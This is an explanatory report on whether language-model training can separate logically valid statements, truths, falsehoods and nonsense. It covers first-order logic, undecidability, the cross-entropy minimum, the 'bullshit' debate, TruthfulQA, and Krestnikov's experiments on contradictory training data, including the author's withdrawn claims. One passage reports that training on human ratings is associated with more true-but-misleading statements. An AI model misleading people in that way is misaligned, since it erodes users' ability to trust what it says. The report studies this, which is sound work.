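# Can Language Model Training Tell Logically Valid Statements from Nonsense?

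## What do validity, truth, falsehood and nonsense mean here, and what is being claimed?

Language models are computer programs that assign probabilities to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which includes textbooks and proofs as well as rumours, fiction, advertising and honest mistakes. The training procedure applies the same arithmetic to all of it. Critics conclude that the model has no means of telling a theorem of logic from a plain falsehood.

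The conclusion is harder to assess than it looks because "valid", "true", "false" and "nonsense" mark different distinctions, and "the model" can mean the model after either the first or the last stage of training.

### A small formal language

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. It has names for objects, predicate letters for properties and relations, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and two quantifiers, ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines a formula as a string built by fixed rules. An interpretation supplies a collection of objects, called the domain, and specifies which of those objects each predicate letter applies to. A formula is true or false only under an interpretation.

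If B stands for "is a bird" and F for "can fly", the formula ∀x (Bx → Fx) reads "every bird can fly". It is true exactly when "if it is a bird, it can fly" holds of every object in the domain. Suppose the domain contains only a sparrow, a bat and a penguin. The statement holds of the sparrow. It also holds of the bat, which is not a bird, because an if-then statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It fails for the penguin, so the formula is false. If the penguin is removed from the domain, the same formula is true.

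Logicians call a formula valid when it is true under every interpretation, and this is the only sense in which a single statement is "logically valid" here. For example, ∀x (Fx ∨ ¬Fx), which can be read as "everything either can fly or cannot", is valid because it is true for any domain and any meaning of F. Six short strings show how validity differs from related properties.

| String | Reading | Status | Why |
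|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x (Fx ∨ ¬Fx) | Every animal can fly or cannot | Valid | True under every interpretation |
| ∃x (Fx ∧ ¬Fx) | Some animal both can and cannot fly | Contradictory | False under every interpretation |
| ∃x (Bx ∧ ¬Fx) | Some bird cannot fly | Contingently true | True because penguins exist; false in a world of sparrows |
| ∀x (Bx → Fx) | Every bird can fly | Contingently false | False because penguins exist; true in a world of sparrows |
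| ∀ → (x B | None | Ill-formed | No rule of the language produces it |
| All raths are uffish | None | Meaningless | Good grammar, but the words stand for nothing |

Counting parentheses is enough to identify the ill-formed string, without any knowledge of birds or any other subject. Every formula has as many left parentheses as right ones, but this string has one left parenthesis and no right one.

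The meaningless string, "all raths are uffish", comes from *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), a set of logic problems for language models written in two versions, one in English and one in invented words after Lewis Carroll. Nobody can say whether the sentence is true, but it still has a logical form, ∀x (Fx → Gx), and one can infer from it that if Zindle is a rath, then Zindle is uffish. Similarly, "every rath is a rath" is valid in form although "rath" means nothing, so the contrast between valid statements and nonsense is not perfectly clean. Nonsense here means text that is ill-formed or has no recoverable meaning. A falsehood such as "every bird can fly" is not nonsense, since one has to understand it to see that it is untrue.

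Which statements count as valid depends on the logic being used. This report uses classical logic, as is usual in mathematics and computer science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rivals, among them intuitionistic logic, whose advocates do not accept "P or not P" as a general law and so would dispute the first row of the table.

### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians apply "valid" to arguments as well as to formulas. An argument is valid when no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false, so a valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though every line is false. A sound argument is a valid one whose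 premises are true, so its conclusion is also true.

The reverse case, an invalid argument whose premises and conclusion are all true, misleads people more often. Consider the argument "All popes live at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; therefore John Paul II is a pope." All three statements were true while he was in office, but the argument is invalid because the premises would still be true if he were a gardener living there. To prove an argument invalid, one describes a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which logicians call a countermodel. Rabern and colleagues give a very small one for the same pattern, "all F are G; a is G; therefore a is F". Let the domain contain only the numbers 0 and 1, let F apply only to 0, let G apply to both, and let a be 1. Then both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

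A valid formula is the conclusion of a valid argument with no premises, and an argument with finitely many premises is valid exactly when the formula "if all the premises, then the conclusion" is valid. Valid formulas can therefore be built from false statements. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*. From "the Earth revolves around the sun" and "if the Earth revolves around the sun, the Earth does not have seasons", it follows that the Earth does not have seasons. This argument is valid even though its second premise is false.

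A learner could therefore sort sentences perfectly into true and false without having learned to recognise validity. It might misjudge both the toaster and pope examples because it judged each conclusion by its plausibility, meaning how likely it seems to be true of the actual world. Learning to recognise valid forms, even perfectly, would also not teach a learner facts about the world, such as facts about penguins.

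Most of the text that language models learn from is in ordinary language, where a sentence's grammar doesn't always show its logical form. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" entails that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck", which has the same grammar, does not entail that Clinton is a duck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair to explain why logicians prefer artificial languages. It also discusses the disputed case of "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married", which seems impossible to fault but does not have a valid surface form. Many logicians would add the unstated premise that all bachelors are unmarried. A claim about whether a model recognises validity in English is therefore always partly a claim about how it handles the translation from English into logical form.

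### What a machine can settle about validity

The definition of validity quantifies over every interpretation, and there are infinitely many, some with infinite domains. Nobody can check them one by one. Proof offers a way round. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few simple rules. In his doctoral thesis of 1930 Kurt Gödel showed that such a system can be complete, meaning that every valid formula has a proof. The converse, soundness, holds as well: only valid formulas have one. (This is "sound" as a property of a whole proof system, a different use of the word from the one for arguments.)

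A machine can use this to list the valid formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes a procedure in which the machine writes down every string of characters, in order of length, and tests whether each one is a proof. The test is mechanical, so proof checkers, which are programs that apply it to proofs written by people or other programs, can serve in training. Whenever a string passes, the machine adds the proof's last line to a list. Every valid formula eventually reaches the list, and no other formula ever does.

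To learn whether a formula is valid, one starts the machine and waits for the formula to appear. A valid formula eventually appears and an invalid one never does, but while waiting, an observer can't tell whether the formula will appear later. It helps to watch for the formula's negation too, since a contradictory formula has a valid negation, and to try small countermodels in parallel. Still, none of these searches settles some formulas. One example is the statement that if a relation is transitive and nothing bears it to itself, then some object bears it to nothing. This is true in every finite domain but false of the whole numbers with "less than", because every number is less than some other. So neither the formula nor its negation has a proof, and a search for a finite countermodel never ends. A mathematician can quickly see that the formula is not valid by thinking about an infinite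 domain.

In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that no general method can determine whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the search for such a method as the main problem of mathematical logic, under the name *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936) extended an earlier unsolvability result of Church's to Hilbert and Ackermann's first-order system. Turing (1936) constructed a formula for each computing machine that amounts to the claim that if the machine starts in a given state and follows given instructions, a 0 eventually appears on its tape. He showed that the formula is provable exactly when the machine does print a 0. A general test for provability would therefore also be a general test for whether a machine ever prints a 0, and he had proved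 earlier in the same paper that no such test exists.

Turing distinguished this result from Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem of 1931, which concerns truth about the natural numbers. No computable list of axioms yields all and only the truths of arithmetic. By contrast, a machine can list all and only the valid formulas of first-order logic, though it cannot do the same for the formulas that are not valid.

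These theorems imply that any program that always answers "valid" or "not valid" after a bounded amount of computation must be wrong about some formulas. This applies to language models however they are trained, so such errors are not evidence about next-token training in particular. Undecidability also doesn't make ordinary cases hard. Truth tables settle every formula that has only connectives and no quantifiers, and Rabern and colleagues drew their problems from first-order formulas with at most two variables and no identity sign, for which a decision method exists.

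### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that next-token training adjusts.

The training program gives the model the opening of a passage and checks what probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the passage is "Every bird can fly" and the model, given "Every bird can", assigns "fly" a probability of 0.5. The penalty is then 0.69. It would be only 0.11 if the probability were 0.9, and 4.6 if it were 0.01. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to more text. The average penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy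 loss, which training lowers. When passages contradict each other about birds, a short calculation gives the probabilities that minimize this loss.

Developers run this procedure over trillions of tokens in the first stage of training, called pretraining. The pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it tends to follow a proof with more proof and a horoscope with more horoscope. Morishita and colleagues suspect that human writing contains few good examples of strict step-by-step deduction, because people mostly think by reflex. They take the weak logic of earlier models as a sign of this, but they did not count such examples in the training corpora.

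Post-training covers everything after that. Developers keep adjusting the same parameters, but with material chosen for a purpose: example answers written by people, ratings of the model's answers by people or other programs, or rewards for passing an automatic check, such as reaching the known solution to a mathematical problem. The public mostly uses post-trained models, often with a search engine or calculator attached.

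### Three readings of the claim

The claim "Training cannot tell a theorem from a falsehood" may be about the loss function alone. It would then mean that the formula for the loss contains a probability and a logarithm but no term for truth or validity. We can check this by writing down the loss and working out which probabilities minimise it, so experiments on models are not relevant.

A bolder critic claims that, after training on all those passages, nothing in the pretrained model's parameters or behaviour separates well-founded statements from the rest. The remark about the loss does not establish this by itself, because the loss has no term for grammar or matching parentheses either, and whether a model learns those depends on the model and its text. The evidence has to come from models without post-training, ideally ones whose training text the experimenters controlled, so that they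 know how often each answer appeared and in what context. The choice of measurement also matters. A model might assign the truer sentence no higher probability and still represent the two differently, or it might answer correctly when asked and yet continue a false passage with more falsehoods.

The strongest version of the claim is that the fully trained system cannot make the distinction, even after training on examples, ratings and rewards that depend on right answers. Tests of finished systems provide direct evidence about this claim but much less about pretraining, because a success may come from any of the later stages. Rabern and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, scored 86.3% on judging which conclusions follow but only 10.0% on constructing countermodels. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025 after further training for extended reasoning, scored above 98% on both.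 Generalizing from either system to all language models would therefore have been a mistake. The two systems also differ in more than their post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference in scores.

Each reading also leaves open which distinction the model supposedly fails to make. Rejecting a garbled string, doubting that every bird can fly, and accepting the argument about the toasters are separate abilities, and a model could have the first without the other two.

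## What does next-token training reward when texts disagree?

Next-token training rewards a model for giving each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows all the preceding text in the training data. This frequency matching follows from the formula for the loss, whether or not the more common continuation is true. But most long passages occur only once, so a model has to generalise from other passages, and the formula does not specify how.

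### The minimum of the loss

For a corpus of N tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where q stands for the model's probabilities. Consider only the places where the question "Can every bird fly?" comes before. Suppose "No" follows in a share p of them and "Yes" in the rest. If the model gives "No" the probability q and "Yes" the probability 1 − q, its average loss at these places is

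L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive above that, so the loss is lowest at q = p. With more than two answers the loss is the sum of two parts:

Σ pᵢ log(1/pᵢ) + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first part, the entropy, measures how much the documents disagree and does not depend on q. The second part is never negative and is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ.

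Suppose 100 documents contain the question, and 70 answer "No" and 30 answer "Yes". If we measure the loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, a model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of one bit per document.

| Probability given to "No" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.37 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 |

The loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7. "No" is the true answer, because of penguins, but a model that gives it 0.99 has a higher loss than one that gives each answer 0.5. If the numbers were reversed and 70 documents said "Yes", the loss would be lowest when the model gave that false answer 0.7, again at 0.88 bits. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. *What pretraining teaches* lists truthfulness among the properties that the objective does not directly optimise.

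Real models also divide their predictions in this way. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* reports an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had two conflicting figures for one height, 1,611 and 1,622 metres. The model gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" 23.68%. Both figures presumably occur in its training text, but without a count of how often each occurs, we cannot tell whether the probabilities match the frequencies.

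A system does not have to give answers in these proportions. Its operator can set the "temperature", which controls how the system picks a token from the probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so if the documents split 70–30, it gives the majority's answer every time. This makes the system more accurate if the majority is right and less accurate if the majority is wrong.

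Scattered errors also give the correct answer an advantage that doesn't depend on a preference for truth. Suppose half the documents give the right answer and the other half make ten different mistakes equally often. A model that matches these frequencies assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each mistake 0.05. The right answer is ten times as likely as any single mistake, although the model has only copied frequencies. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, points out that comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time therefore proves little. A fair test compares the probability of the correct answer with the total probability of all the wrong answers.

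The result for single tokens also applies to whole documents, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, any distribution of texts therefore has a next-token predictor that fits it perfectly.

Training may still fail to find that predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. During training, the model sees the correct path up to each step, so it can fit almost every step by looking up the single link that leads on from the last point. Only the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal, and the shortcut removes much of the training signal that could have taught the model to do this. Two types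 of network, a Transformer and a Mamba model, failed on new puzzles of the same kind. A model's mistake therefore doesn't prove that its training text contained the mistake.

### Frequency given what?

The 100 documents differ in kind. Suppose 50 are field guides, of which 48 answer "No", and 50 are pages of nursery rhymes, of which 22 answer "No", so the total is still 70. A model that ignores the difference can do no better than an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that infers the kind of document from the preceding text can give "No" a probability of 0.96 in the guides and 0.44 in the rhymes, which lowers its average loss to 0.62 bits. The loss thus rewards the model for telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, as long as they also differ in style, subject or layout, but not for preferring the reliable ones. After a nursery rhyme, the best prediction is still "Yes", with a probability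 of 0.56.

Taken literally, the derivation constrains a model's predictions even less when the prompt is new. A long passage usually occurs only once in the corpus, so whatever followed it did so 100% of the time. A model that matched every such frequency would have memorised its training text, and the formula would not constrain its predictions for a passage outside that text. Those predictions depend on which training passages the model treats as similar and what it has stored about them.

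### Rules are cheaper than lists

Cross-entropy has a second interpretation, as a measure of compression, which Krestnikov traces to Claude Shannon's 1948 work. A compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store a token of probability q in about log₂(1/q) bits. The total loss in bits is therefore roughly the length of the compressed corpus, so lowering the loss compresses the text further. Under the minimum description length principle, a rule from statistics, the best model is the one that minimises the length of the compressed corpus plus the length of the model itself.

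Suppose 1,000 questions each state whether two sentences, P and Q, are true and ask whether "if P then Q" is true. Each question uses a different pair of sentences, but one truth table answers them all. The table has one entry for each of the four combinations of truth values, so storing it takes four bits plus a short instruction for reading it. A model that has stored the table incurs no loss on any further question of this kind.

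If 1,000 coin flips replace the answers, the number of bits needed to encode them rises to about 1,000, one for each flip. No encoding can avoid this, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible sequences. Fewer than one in 500 sequences can be shortened by even ten bits.

In ordinary text some of the answers follow the rule and others are slips. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, scattered at random. To record which ones are wrong takes nearly 880 bits, against four for the table. A model without room for the exceptions does best to store the table and give its answer a probability of 0.7. It then favours the correct answer even on the 300 questions for which its training text supplied only the wrong one. On those questions the model departs from the local frequency, and it does so because of the objective, with no help from any label marking the truth. (A larger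 model that goes over the same questions many times can memorise the slips as well, and its loss falls further.)

By this argument, training rewards regularity, and it rewards true statements only so far as they are the regular ones. The correct table for "if P then Q" has a single "false", for P true and Q false. Changing the entry for P false and Q true to "false" as well gives the correct table for "P if and only if Q", which also takes four bits. Text by writers who consistently confuse the two phrases therefore takes no more space to store than text by writers who don't. Likewise, if people regularly commit the fallacy in the pope example, a model lowers its loss by learning to predict that invalid step.

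A false rule may take more bits to encode in a varied corpus. The correct table also helps to predict computer programs, proofs and descriptions of circuits, while the altered one helps only with the documents that contain the confusion. A model of the whole corpus therefore needs the correct table anyway, and has to store both the altered one and a note on when it applies. But the difference is a few bits, and we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether it affects what a real network learns. Krestnikov trained networks on contradictory mathematics partly to find out, and concluded that compression was still "motivation, not a measured mechanism".

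### The dispute over indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this definition to ChatGPT in 2024. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from a design aimed at producing text that reads as though a person wrote it. They grant that true sentences will often be the likelier ones, since people are right more often than chance, but a bluffing student also gets many things right without caring about the truth.

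Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, doubts that a machine without a mind can be called "indifferent", just as nobody would call the wind indifferent to what it says when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees. Her proposed test, which does not depend on mental states, is whether a system asked for a fact produces a statement without first assessing whether it is true. By this standard, language models can bullshit but don't have to. In the autumn of 2023, she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October it produced a detailed story that included photographers. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of any such incident. Fisher suspects that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible answers. Two conversations are weak evidence for that, and because they were with a finished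 product, they are little help in understanding pretraining.

Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that the second claim does not follow from the first. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about firms, because she relies on accurate beliefs to make that profit. Similarly, being able to distinguish truth from falsehood might be very useful for predicting the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that models must have this ability. They note that some settings create little pressure towards accurate beliefs, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

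The comparison is weak because the investor's profit depends on how the firms actually perform, whereas a model's loss depends on what people wrote. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues along these lines that a model's internal states are correct or incorrect only by the standard of learning the data, so even a state that represents the world is not a belief, because a belief is correct only if it is true. That may settle whether such states should be called beliefs, but it doesn't refute Levinstein and Herrmann's main point. An internal state can separate true statements from false ones whatever philosophers call it, and training favours such a state wherever the texts follow the facts. For example, representing something about the moon helps a model predict the next figure in a tide table, while representing the habits of astrologers helps it predict the next line of a horoscope.

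There is evidence that some networks represent what their text is about. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates honesty from accuracy, cites Othello-GPT, a network that internally represents the board in the game of Othello. This counts against Shanahan's general argument, though representing a board is not the same as distinguishing truth from falsehood in general.

Language models can also become more indifferent to truth after pretraining. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index to measure this and finds that training on human ratings is associated with higher scores and with more statements that are true but misleading. If this holds up, the next-token objective cannot be the only cause of the indifference.

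### Common misconceptions as a test

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) compares a language model to a compass. The needle responds to the Earth's magnetic field and has no contact with geographic north, but it still helps travellers find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. A compass misleads where magnetic and geographic north differ, which suggests that a language model may mislead on questions where many people write the same false thing.

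For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) collected 817 such questions on health, law, superstitions and other subjects. They distinguish two reasons for a false answer. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had failed to learn multiplication from its training text. When it answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it was probably repeating what people write. Lin and colleagues call the second kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the training text. Better prediction should reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

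The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. To check whether the wording of the questions caused this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on the trivia questions, as they do on most tests.

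Some features of the test make its results harder to interpret. It counts "No comment" as truthful, which helps small models in the comparison because they often gave uninformative answers. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. The prompts changed how often GPT-3 was truthful but not, to a significant degree, how often it was both truthful and informative, so much of the improvement came from less committal answers. In a multiple-choice version, where models could not evade the question, larger models again did worse, but no model significantly outperformed random guessing. The human score came from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Lin and colleagues had also discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend and was not used to select the questions, so its results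 are better evidence for imitation.

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These did better, though the best still scored well below humans. The improvement fits their advice that developers should rely less on size and more on training with other objectives. It does not show that next-token prediction had begun to favour truth, because the newer models did not rely on it alone.

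The questions and their reference answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model's high score may partly reflect training on text about the test. Lin and colleagues also warn that a high score does not imply truthfulness in specialised fields. The test is still useful as evidence about the training objective. Krestnikov (2026) argues that the original result is what one would expect from an objective with no built-in preference for truth. But the test cannot show how strongly frequency influenced any particular answer, because nobody counted how often each misconception and its correction appeared in these models' training text.

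## Do models trained on contradictory answers come to prefer the correct one?

Small language models come to favour the correct answer slightly when the wrong answers are scattered errors, but in most experiments they show no such preference when the wrong answers all follow one consistent false rule. Krestnikov tested this by generating the training text with a program, which gives the exact counts that *TruthfulQA* lacked. Krestnikov first posted the work as a preprint in March 2026 and withdrew several of its claims in later revisions.

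### Two solutions to every problem

The program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. One problem, for example, is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

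In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. The program changed one step to a plausible but incorrect result, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, and made an unrelated change in the next problem. In another version, the errors were coherent: one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type. The false rule for brackets multiplied only the first term, so 3(2x + 5) became 6x + 5.

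Krestnikov then trained networks from scratch on each corpus. The main ones had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and none had post-training. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would give them equal probability.

### Counting all the wrong answers

The first version of the preprint scored models by pairwise accuracy, the fraction of problems where the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Errors spread across many different wrong answers inflate this measure. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and each of 16 wrong answers 0.05, its pairwise accuracy is 100%, even though the wrong answers have a combined probability of 0.8.

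The revised version therefore lists every wrong solution that the program could have produced for a problem and calculates

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)).

In the example the share is 20%. A model that matches the frequencies in its corpus has a share of exactly 50%, because half the solutions to each problem are correct. This is true whether the model has memorised the particular error in the corpus or spreads the other half of its probability over all the possible errors. A share above 50% therefore indicates a preference for the correct answer, but a share below 50% is ambiguous, because a model that is bad at algebra also gives a lot of probability to wrong answers.

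Pairwise accuracy is also a reasonable measure if there is only one possible wrong answer. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of existing models trained further on invented facts, uses this kind of comparison, defining a model's belief as its preference between a true statement and one specific counterfactual.

The two measures give very different pictures of the models trained with random errors.

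| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% |

The 86-million-parameter model had a pairwise accuracy of 87.4% and gave 59.0% of the probability to correct answers. The preference is real, but it is nine percentage points above frequency matching, whereas pairwise accuracy suggests 37. The three smaller models favored the correct answer in most comparisons but still gave more than half of the probability to errors.

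These low shares partly reflect a lack of skill, so they don't show that the small models preferred errors. In a control experiment on a related set of problems, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus without errors, for which the ideal share is 100%. The 3.5-million-parameter model reached only 64%, while the largest reached 99.7%.

### Random errors against a consistent rule

The 59% result was similar in a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. There the share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters and 57.6% at only 12 million. A model can thus come to prefer correct solutions without seeing two conflicting solutions to the same problem, because it can learn the general method from the correct solutions to other problems.

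The preference also persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. In one test, each problem had one correct solution and four with random errors, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%, or 31% on problems whose correct and incorrect solutions had the same length. Length matters because shorter texts usually have a higher probability. Both figures are well above 20%, though the test had only two training runs and the model still gave most of the probability to errors.

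The correct answer had no such advantage over coherent errors. Among solutions of equal length, its share was between 46.7% and 49.3% across the four model sizes, and between 49.3% and 49.9% in the corpus where each problem appeared once. This roughly fits the earlier argument that a consistent false rule takes about as much space to store as the true one.

When coherent errors were more common than correct solutions, the models preferred the errors. A model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution on 72% of the problems when 60% of its training solutions were false, and on 90% when 80% were false. These figures come from pairwise comparisons, which are fair here because each problem had only one wrong solution.

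Krestnikov reports one exception, in a separate series of experiments where the wrong answers followed a single rule at first and became more varied in three further steps. With the single rule, the correct answer should have had no advantage, but its share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% for the smallest model to 55.6% for the largest. One possible explanation is that this false rule was harder for a small network to carry out than the correct one, which would also fit the smaller advantage in larger models. The experiments don't establish this, but the exception does mean that the consistency of the errors alone doesn't determine whether a model will favor the correct answer.

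The models' own answers also differed between the two corpora. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training with random errors and 35.6% after training with coherent ones. A preference for truth isn't needed to explain this gap, because the program always took the model's most probable next token, which favours the correct answer when the errors are scattered but not when they agree. The gap is still important for users, because scattered errors in the training text do less harm to the answers they see.

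### New problems and larger models

The 59.0% share comes from problems in the training corpus. Another experiment trained models on 500,000 texts, each with an even chance of being correct, then tested them on about 2,500 problems they had never seen. The models included some built on GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, and some on Qwen3, a newer design from Alibaba. The table gives the shares among answers of equal length.

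| Design and parameters | Random errors | Coherent errors | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 86 million | 45.5% | 52.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2, 202 million | 48.5% | 51.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-2, 413 million | 51.2% | 50.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3, 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3, 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 97.2% |

On new problems, the 86-million-parameter model had no measurable preference for the correct answer. It answered 45.5% of them correctly, half the 91.0% that the same design reached when its training text had no errors. This is roughly what we would expect from a model that gives each answer as often as it appeared in training and also gets some of the algebra wrong.

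Only the two Qwen3 models preferred the correct answer clearly more than 50% of the time. The largest GPT-2 model did so 52.3% of the time in one run and 50.1% in another, so the difference between the models with 413 and 418 million parameters seems to come from their design rather than their size. However, when problems whose answers differ in length are included, the 474-million-parameter Qwen3 model preferred the correct answer only 49.6% of the time. There are good reasons to compare answers of equal length, but a preference visible only in that subset is weak evidence about language models in general.

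### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov also tested errors that varied from problem to problem but followed a hidden pattern. Each wrong answer was a·b plus a number from a fixed table of ten, and a digit in the problem determined which one. Someone who did not know the pattern would see ten different kinds of error, but a model that learned it could predict the error.

With this pattern, the correct answer's share fell below 50% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. At 86 million parameters, it was 40.9%. When the choice depended on two or three digits instead of one, the models learned the pattern less well and the share rose back to about 50%. This suggests that the share depends on whether the model can predict the errors, rather than on how many different errors there are.

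The models had only partly learned the pattern. Counting only the correct answer and the wrong answer that the pattern predicts, models with at least 418 million parameters gave the correct one between 64% and 72% of the probability. That share would be about 91% if a model had learned nothing of the pattern and 50% if it had learned it completely. The correct answer was more probable than the predicted wrong answer, even though its share was below half when all possible answers were counted.

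A model can prefer the correct answer to the predicted error and still give the correct answer less than half of the total probability. For example, suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45, the predicted error 0.24, and all other errors a combined 0.31. The correct answer then has 65% of the probability shared between it and the predicted error. A low total share may therefore mean that the model was less sure of the correct answer, not that it preferred the false one. The corpora with predictable errors also contained different problems from those with random errors, so the models may not have been equally good at solving them. Krestnikov therefore treats the shift as measured but its cause as unresolved.

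### What the author withdrew

The first version claimed that a second false rule was enough to restore a preference for truth. In models of 3.5 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 46.6% with one false rule, 77.6% when the program chose at random between two, and 88.3% with ten. Krestnikov's explanation was that multiple rules would make the false solutions harder to compress, because recording which rule applied to which problem takes extra information.

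The share measure shows no such effect. It was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The extra rules split the probability of error among more answers, which made it easier for the correct answer to be more probable than each wrong one.

The broader claim that a model's preference for truth grows as the errors become harder to compress failed for the same reason. In the series that began with a single rule, the 86-million-parameter model's preference did not increase as the errors became more varied, with shares of 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The first version had also found that pairwise accuracy tended to be higher when the errors were harder for an ordinary file-compression program to compress. Krestnikov no longer counts this as evidence, since adding rules raises both compression difficulty and accuracy.

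The experiment on ordinary prose was also flawed. It replaced the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or by a fixed scheme in which, for example, every "France" became "Japan". Pairwise accuracy was about 71% with random replacements and 46% with the fixed scheme. But a random replacement can be any of thousands of names, so a model with no preference between the original name and the replacements as a group would still favor the original in almost every comparison with a single replacement.

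Calculating the share did not make this result informative. Krestnikov listed an average of 2,764 false alternatives for each paragraph in one set. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text gave the correct version a share of at most 5.6%, when it should have been close to 100%. So we can't tell from this experiment whether models favour truth over random errors in ordinary prose. The result for the fixed scheme is more informative because each paragraph had only one false version. In that case, the models had no preference for the true version.

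The first version also reported a run on educational web pages in which 8% of the text was contradictory mathematics, and described it as a test at about one billion parameters. The revised version lists the web-text model at 490 million parameters and treats its pairwise scores as descriptive only. The revision also includes larger models, but they were trained only on synthetic mathematics, mostly with two runs per condition, and their training covered less than half of the corpus.

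These corrections make the remaining results more credible. The author has also published the code and the means to regenerate the training corpora exactly, so other researchers can easily check the work. So far, one person has done all of it, using models far smaller than commercial ones and a subject in which a program can list all the mistakes. The results are evidence of a modest preference for correct answers over unpredictable errors in some networks, but they give no reason to expect that preference to protect a model from a popular misconception.

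### Older work on wrong labels

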